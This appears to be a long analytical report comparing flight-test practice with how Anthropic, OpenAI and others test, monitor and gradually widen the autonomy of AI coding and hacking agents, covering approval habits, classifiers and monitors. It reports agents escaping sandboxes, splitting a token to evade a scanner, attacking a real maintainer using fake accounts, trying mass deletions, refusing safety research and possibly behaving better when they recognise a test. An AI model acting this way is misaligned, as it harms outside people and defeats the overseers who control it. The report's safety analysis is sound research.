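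In August, Anthropic's staff had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An internal study published in October found that interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six times as many hours as those employees. The agents still spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

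People's attention has therefore become the scarce resource. A Russian news report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), gives the company's estimate that in some teams reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Employees described checking results as a serious constraint on using more agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

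overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose that writing code takes 80% of an engineer's time, reviewing takes 20%, and agents make the writing eight times faster. The whole job then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the job would go only five times faster if the engineer reviewed as before. Going beyond that requires spending less time on review, either by having machines do some of it or by reading less. So a company that wants more speed has an ongoing reason to raise the limit on unread work.

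### What users come to allow by habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, though they could change this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, most of them by customers. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, that share had risen to more than 40%. The increase was gradual, and no particular event seems to have triggered it.

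Claude Code's longest stretches of unattended work also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. A typical turn, from when it starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that people were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

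Anthropic supports that inference with a METR estimate that one of its models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It notes that task length describes difficulty, not how long the model runs. The inference still needs care, because an engineer would not raise an aircraft's speed limit on a 50% success rate, and the estimate doesn't cover what the agent does when it fails, which matters most for safety.

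Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, since a person who reads along can catch an error that no single approval prompt would reveal. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. The higher interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people were steering the work than that they were guarding against damage.

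Anthropic's own staff showed a similar trend. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because success rose, the drop in interventions probably largely reflects better work by the agents. Staff may also have become less attentive, but the average alone would not show this.

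The later article on auto mode has stronger evidence that users approved requests out of habit. They approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for whole tasks, so they were willing to say no when the question seemed worth reading. Half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

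To test how well human approval stops dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who had seen few requests and about 5% among those who had seen 50 or more. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

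The testers worked in somebody else's code with nothing of their own to lose, so employees protecting their own systems may well do better. Anthropic also ran the study to justify a product change. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people get used to pressing "yes". The automated check blocked 800 of the commands that the testers approved and missed 110. The testers stopped only 6 that the check missed, so adding a tired human after the check would have raised the number of catches from 937 to 943.

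### Checks before and during internal use

Anthropic has replaced approvals given out of habit with *auto mode*, which is now the default for all of its staff's work in Claude Code. Auto mode sends each proposed action to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It is designed never to approve some of these, such as sending company code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

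When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval of every action. This is a stopping rule in the flight-test sense, because Anthropic fixed the numbers beforehand. However, a person then makes the decisions, and in the tester study people were the weaker check.

Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped two other serious actions by internal agents. One agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, in a long session, tried to stop processes across work units equivalent to about two thousand machines and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of specialised processors. Both agents had access to far more than their tasks required.

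An outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, has also tested auto mode. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Holding some attacks back made the result more trustworthy, just as engineers trust a flutter prediction more when it matches a flight they did not use to make it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile examples and is a poor guide to ordinary use.

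Anthropic also uses an online monitor to examine each action by its research and engineering agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Reviewing a billion decisions by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for roughly 8,700 people.

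A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards to find behaviour that builds up gradually or across several agents. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 session records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. The company's safety reviewers therefore see roughly one in one to two million, although the employees who run the agents will have looked at some of the others. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the automated stages rank the cases, and Anthropic's published percentages don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

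An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters Anthropic's codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures, bugs that human engineers had missed. But the reviewer comes from the same family of models as the agents that now write most of the code, so it might share their blind spots and overlook the mistakes they tend to make.

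Checks on whether a model is fit for wider use are less frequent. Anthropic publishes risk reports with a section on the danger of letting models automate research, and METR has reviewed two of them. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey Anthropic had cited gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems such as the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could considerably speed up research well before it automated all of it.

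In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August 2026 report, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. A flight-test team would have had little use for learning, two aircraft later, that an earlier reading might have exceeded a limit. However, METR published its assessment, whereas Everest's 1953 advice about the F-100 went only to the Air Force.

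The company decides which model its staff may use, which actions the classifier always refuses, and what has to happen before code enters the shared codebase. Employees decide, without advance approval, how ambitious a task to hand over, how many agents to run, and how much of the result to read. People's growing trust affects the employees' choices most. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time to form habits.

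### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI built a model to work on one problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI credits it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Staff used the model in a limited, monitored way before any release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI is unusually frank about what went wrong.

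Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. The new model often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's rules instead, which require entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its result publicly.

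OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. The harm was small and the contest arguably benefited, but the agent had used a security weakness to do something its instructions forbade.

The hour matters because the sandbox had been adequate for models that gave up after a few attempts, but failed once an agent could keep trying for long enough. By lengthening the task, OpenAI had in effect widened the agent's access without changing the access settings. Testing task length and access separately would not have revealed this, much as raising only the X-2's speed did not reveal the danger of turning at that speed.

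In a second incident, the model got past a check on single actions. While working on a problem, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It stated in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, but OpenAI's scanner checked only for tokens.

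OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations, which it used to test later versions.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been forgetting them during long sessions.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users better ways to inspect a long session and see what the agent had done.

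OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new protections in place. The monitor caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI described all those the monitor missed as low-severity. The company gave staff limited access again and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It also began adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often.

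This is good testing practice in several respects. OpenAI limited the first exposure, watched it, stopped when the results did not match expectations, changed the system, and tested it again before going on. By contrast, Gulfstream kept flying after two unexplained rolls, and Thompson's group flew the M2-F2 again without changing it. OpenAI also gave up work it wanted done when it withdrew the model.

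The retest used cases that OpenAI already knew about. It can show that the new protections work on old failures, but it is poor evidence about new ones. Apollo's held-out attacks were a better test in this respect. OpenAI gave no catch rates, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions. A replayed session may also differ from the original, as the company points out, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

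I would also question the severity ratings if they are based on what happened instead of what could have happened. In one of the missed cases, an agent issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, an agent tried, for no good reason, to connect to other employees' machines and failed. A flight tester would call the first case a near miss, like the tenth take-off at Roswell, and would ask what would have happened if the command had run. Even then, the damage might have been slight, because the agent could affect only one unit of computing.

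The session monitor also lets the user tell the agent to continue after an alert that seems false. That is sensible when alerts are rare and informative. If OpenAI's adjustments fail to keep them rare, its staff may start approving almost everything, as Anthropic's testers did by the fiftieth request.

### The flight-test cycle beside internal use

The comparison with flight testing is this report's own and does not appear in OpenAI's account. The table shows which parts correspond and the most important difference in each case.

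| Flight testing | Internal use of AI agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnels, ground tests and simulators | Evaluations before staff get the model | OpenAI's evaluations suited shorter tasks and missed the failures |
| Small starting envelope | A few users, a sandbox and monitoring | An agent can search for ways out of its sandbox |
| Planned test point | Whatever task an employee needs done | Nobody sets the conditions beforehand |
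| Strain gauges and telemetry | Monitors and session records | They record actions, with no agreed measure of margin |
| Small step, usually in one direction | Longer tasks, wider permissions, more agents | Several limits widen together, some through habit |
| Comparison with the prediction | Review of incidents and replayed sessions | There is seldom a numerical prediction to compare with |
| Stopping rule | Blocked actions, paused sessions, withdrawn access | Some rules are fixed in advance, others depend on judgement |
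| Safety review board | Company staff, with outside reviews of some reports | METR's reviews came months after the models they covered |

The largest difference from flight testing is probably the lack of planned test points. An experimental pilot flies only to learn something, whereas an employee who gives an agent a night's work wants the work done. The company learns how the agent behaves mostly on the tasks that staff happen to need, so the dangerous combination of a long task, broad access and a poorly written instruction may first come up during ordinary work. Gulfstream's test take-offs were partly like this too, since the team was trying to reach a promised take-off distance as well as to learn how the wing behaved.

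AI developers have some advantages that flight-test teams never had. They can run thousands of copies of an agent in a sandbox before one touches a real system, keep a complete record of its actions, and try the same situation again after a failure. Many of an agent's mistakes can also be undone. By Anthropic's own automated estimate, only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. These advantages should make small steps much easier for an AI developer than for NASA. How much they help depends on whether sandbox tests predict behaviour in real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR's own evaluators, reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

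AI agents also change faster than aircraft. After maintenance alone, NASA planned to recheck the X-59 at a condition it had already flown. A new model can differ from the old one in ways that a list of its components wouldn't show. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, persisted where earlier ones had given up. Developers rerun their evaluations on each model, but the permissions that users have built up can carry over. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program applies to the command, whichever model issues it, so the trust that someone formed over hundreds of sessions with one model could pass to its successor on the first day. Auto mode partly addresses this by suspending the broadest of these rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

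## Whether AI agents give warning before they fail badly

A permission that carries over from one model to its successor is safe only if the successor behaves about as well. Flight testers make a similar assumption whenever they raise an aircraft's speed. Under the step-length condition, they need to measure the remaining margin and have a limit on how fast it can shrink during the next step. An AI developer can meet the same condition only if something measurable gets worse before an agent does serious damage.

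### What could play the part of damping

Damping is a useful warning sign because a crew can measure it on a safe flight, it falls before the wing fails, and zero has a known meaning: vibrations no longer die out. Developers already record a few things that might give similar warning for agents: how often an agent gets a task wrong, how often a person has to step in, and how often the agent breaks its limits in small ways.

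The most careful figures on error rates come from METR, whose staff estimate how long each test task would take a human expert and then fit a curve to an agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a k of about 0.86. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curve gives these failure rates.

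| Time the task takes an expert | Chance that the agent fails |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 1% |
| 3.2 hours | 20% |
| 6.4 hours | 31% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

Errors must rise smoothly here because a logistic curve has no jumps. The curve's steepness is also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, the 50% horizon would be 1.6 times the 80% horizon instead of five times, and k would be more than three times as large. In the step-length condition, L stands for this steepness.

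An error rate also doesn't show what the agent did when it failed. Giving up and deleting a customer's records both count as failures. A developer could see errors rise slowly for months without learning how the rare, destructive ones were changing.

Intervention counts are ambiguous, because a falling count can mean that agents have improved or that supervisors are paying less attention. Either could explain the decline among Anthropic's staff in late 2025.

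Small breaches look more promising as warnings because they are the same kind of event as large ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, counted how often models cheated on its hacking tests by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model cheated at least some of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 12.6% of tests.

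A serious breach occurred in July 2026, when AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

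*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this was by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far each model went on a five-stage scale, from looking into an uninvolved outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them.

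All eight models often reached the first stage, but the share of runs that reached the last stage varied from 0% to 60% across models. The mildest sign is therefore of very little use for predicting which models will go on to do something serious, much as shaking would be a poor stall warning in an aircraft that shook at every speed. The middle stages, such as creating a fake identity, distinguish the models better, but by then the agent is already doing harm outside its task.

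The same experiment suggests that the effect of wider access may not be gradual. When GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's newer models held back, the main reason in their written reasoning was that an attack was harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, it was a practical obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had 0% of runs at the last stage, but GPT-5.5's rate might rise as soon as somebody removed an obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues call these results indicative, because many runs mixed several reasons.

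Asking a model what it thinks of an action may not reveal whether it would take that action. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this on the July incident. They restarted Mythos 5 from just before the attack, with a simulator supplying the replies, and added more and more information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

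The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A monitor could in principle track such a drift, but this one was seen in only a single incident. No developer seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would hold the model and the task fixed, lengthen the run or widen the model's access in small steps, and record the severity of each failure.

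### How much a clean record proves

Without a precursor to measure, a developer has to fall back on counting. Suppose an agent fails badly in a fraction p of its runs, and every run is independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so for large n

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 runs without a bad failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, another 30,000 runs would produce about 90 bad failures. Anthropic's staff had roughly 30,000 agents working at one time in August.

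| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 0.1 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

Even these figures hold only if the runs are independent. A tester learns less from running one scenario ten times than from running ten scenarios once each, because a model that behaves well the first time will probably do so again. A rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 100 scenarios, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, 1,000 clean runs are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the bound rises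 from 0.3% to about 1.6%. Agents that work together can also fail together, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5.1 at 0.3%, or one attempt in roughly 300 runs. If Opus 5.5 had about as many runs, its 0% would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1%, or somewhat more because the runs shared 100 scenarios.

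The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, so even a very large sample can mislead. After three of its models had reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. All four came from hacking tests built by a single outside partner, in which the models had an internet connection that they had been told they did not have. The rate for runs of that kind must be much higher than the overall rate of about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and the scan provides almost no evidence about situations that have not come up yet.

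Flutter testing needs far less data. Counting a thousand safe flights at 300 knots would have given engineers very little idea that the wing in Lind's experiment would break at 460. A few flights were enough because each gave a reading on a continuous scale, and the physics of bending and twisting connected that reading to higher speeds. A clean agent run shows only that the agent did not fail, and no comparable theory connects that result to a longer task or a wider set of permissions.

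Evaluators can make rare failures easier to count by starting tests shortly before the point of failure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These replays are the closest equivalent agents have to planned test points, since the evaluator chooses the conditions and repeats them. They measure how likely the failure is once an agent reaches that point, but a developer would still need to know how often agents reach it in ordinary work. They also require a failure that someone has already found.

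### A new version can move the limit

AISI measured how much a change of model can alter an agent's behaviour. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran the model through simulated hacking exercises and counted how often the model attacked software outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system, and that AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Extending a straight line through the two older models' results would have given about 13% for Astra.

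The table below gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code in the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues. Across Anthropic's models, the share both rose and fell. The figures for OpenAI's models are slightly higher than the September ones because they count attempts.

| Developer | Model | Runs that reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
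| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

A team that had based its permissions on Opus 4.8 would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5. That one change of version moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points, so it is hard to see what value of L anyone could have specified in advance.

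OpenAI's own tests of Astra gave a more favourable result. In browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI tested office work, while AISI tested hacking exercises with the safeguards off, where the model had already failed several times. But a developer looking for a single measure of good behaviour would have seen one measure improve and another worsen. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra's launch announcement left out the independent findings.

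Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. If a person had been answering, each request would have been a nearly ideal warning, because it came before any harm and named the action. Astra would then have been easier to stop than the older models, although it was more dangerous in the test.

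Abilities can also jump. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In its tests, reported in December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

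The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff were watching it and that a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, so the mistake does not explain the difference between the models. Sol's score of zero gave no sign of how close the next version was to succeeding every time, partly because a test with a single pass mark can hide steady progress. Records of how far each model got would probably have shown a less sudden change.

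### An agent may recognise the test

Unlike the air in a flight test, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested, since its training data include a lot of writing about how people test language models. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

In a September 2025 study of the effect, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these mentions and rarer when they added them. The researchers concluded that recognising the test might explain part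 of the improvement.

The problem has since grown. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition that distort test results in opposite directions. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may misbehave more than it would in reality, because nobody seems to be at risk, while a model that realises someone is testing its conduct may behave better than it would in real use.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which they were. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning did so in 24% of runs and the other models' in under 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on a real network. The simulation's flaws matter less for Mythos 5, whose reasoning described outside services as real more often than as simulated.

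In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. The reasoning of Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The fall from 60% to 1% and below could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell which.

Test recognition also weakens the rule of three. If an agent recognised the test in 900 of 1,000 clean runs and behaved differently as a result, only the other 100 count as evidence about ordinary work, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. Even the 3% bound is optimistic, because those 100 runs are probably the less test-like ones and may differ from the rest in other ways.

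In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and they confirmed no cases. But two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research, which left them fewer chances to sabotage it and makes the clean result harder to interpret.

Making tests harder to recognize may help for a while. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, but it reports that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. Developers can also check a model's reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, though this works only as long as the reasoning is a fair record of the model's thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on reasoning about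 how a grader will score the model. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Evaluators still can't dismiss bad results as play-acting. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer whom it called simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. That advice is sound for failures, but a clean run should count for less when the model thinks it is being tested. Evidence that agents behave badly is therefore now easier to interpret than evidence that they behave well.

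### The gauge runs out

METR's time horizon is the closest thing the field has to a speed scale, and agents have reached the end of it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has about 230 of them, the shortest takes one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Only a handful are near the top of that range, so estimates there depend partly on which tasks METR happened to include. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate of 16 hours can mean anything from 8 to 32.

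A test whose tasks are too short to measure an agent's limit is like an airspeed needle resting against its stop. The crew would know that the aircraft was going at least that fast, but its speed could double without changing the reading. Longer tests take a lot of work to build, because someone has to write tasks that take an expert a week and confirm that they do. Meanwhile, agents routinely work on tasks longer than the tests can measure. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours of running time, although running time is not the same measure as the time a human would need.

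Even within the measurable range, a time horizon measured on one kind of work does not apply to another. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for the software and research tasks in the original paper. If a developer measured an agent on code and then deployed it on a company's desktop software, its horizon could be far shorter, and the coding measurement would not show the drop.

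AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing agents could use in a test changed how capable they appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A test with a low cap can therefore show a limit that disappears when a customer or an employee pays for a longer run, much as a model got past OpenAI's sandbox by continuing to try.

### Do small failures come first?

Developers who release models in stages generally accept that tests miss some problems. In 2023, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that releasing increasingly powerful systems lets people learn from experience and adjust, whereas building in secret and releasing one very powerful system would leave no time to do so. On this view, early problems are small because early systems are weak and people trust them with little.

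In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail visibly in those settings and never get the important job. If they are right, the ordinary caution of customers and managers serves much of the purpose of a flight-test programme.

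Much of the 2026 record supports the view that AI agents give warning before they fail badly. The long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff had done little harm by then, and its failures became the basis for new evaluations. AISI turned its own July incident into the test that caught Astra before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced for an earlier model, before agents inside the company used the model more widely. The most worrying behaviour, which the tests had missed, appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control has to rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring.

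Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of very capable AI, think this kind of learning stops when it is most needed. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also from 2025, they divide the future into the time before an AI could overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that engineers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work on the first try in the second.

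Their argument also gives a reason to expect no warning. They hold that training rewards behaviour and can leave a system with aims its makers never intended. A system able to understand its own position would see that revealing those aims early would lead people to correct it or shut it down, so it would behave well until it could succeed. An engineer can look for an abrupt limit in the physics, but here the system itself would withhold the warning. A safe system and a patient dangerous one would both produce clean runs, so no number of clean runs could distinguish them.

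Little in the 2026 record looks like an agent waiting for a good moment to attack. Mythos 5's attack was clumsy, had poor prospects and left a trail for AISI to find. Astra asked before it attacked. OpenAI's long-horizon model explained in its comments to the user that it was getting round a scanner. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's most likely motive was finishing the assigned task, although they call this difficult to analyse. These look like the failures of systems that pursue a narrow goal too hard, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains such failures well.

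Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that today's systems are not capable enough to wait. That means present failures can't count strongly against them, but also that they need other evidence that the ability to wait is coming. Two findings from 2026 are relevant. Newer models recognize tests more often, which a system would need to do to behave differently when watched. Some models also refrained from attacking mainly because of practical obstacles, so their good conduct already depended on whether they could succeed. Neither finding requires a hidden plan, which would be much worse news than either, but they show that two things a system would need in order to wait can arise in ordinary training.

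The record also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that systems get consequential access after they have earned it. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models got access to the open internet because of a misconfiguration, and in AISI's case the connection was a default left over from testing weaker models. Nobody had granted Mythos 5 that access on the basis of earlier performance. A system that gets access by accident skips the less critical settings where the small failures were supposed to appear.

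It is harder to judge how much anyone learned from the warnings. After July, the attack rate fell in Anthropic's later models but was higher in Astra, the OpenAI model released in September. Astra was probably too far along in July for the incident to have shaped much of its training, and Anthropic's rate may have fallen partly because its models recognized the test. After using one incident to find similar failures in a new model, AISI called detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

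The disagreement therefore depends on whether clumsy concealment would appear before competent concealment. If models get better at hiding things gradually, developers should catch some clumsy attempts first, as they have caught clumsy attempts at nearly everything else. But this works only if developers can detect the attempts. Mythos 5's reasoning contained invalid justifications for treating its targets as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that a similar justification would probably have led Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor to miss one of the company's own incidents. The model may not have been hiding anything, but a monitor that relied on its innocent explanation for a harmful action would have recorded no problem.

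## Who is harmed when a test goes wrong

When a failure comes without warning, or nobody acts on the warning, the damage depends on who and what is within reach. Flight-test teams cannot prevent every crash, so they plan tests so that a crash would hurt as few people as possible. AI developers try to do the same by running agents in closed environments, but in the summer of 2026 several of those environments turned out to have a way out.

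### Where a test aircraft can fall

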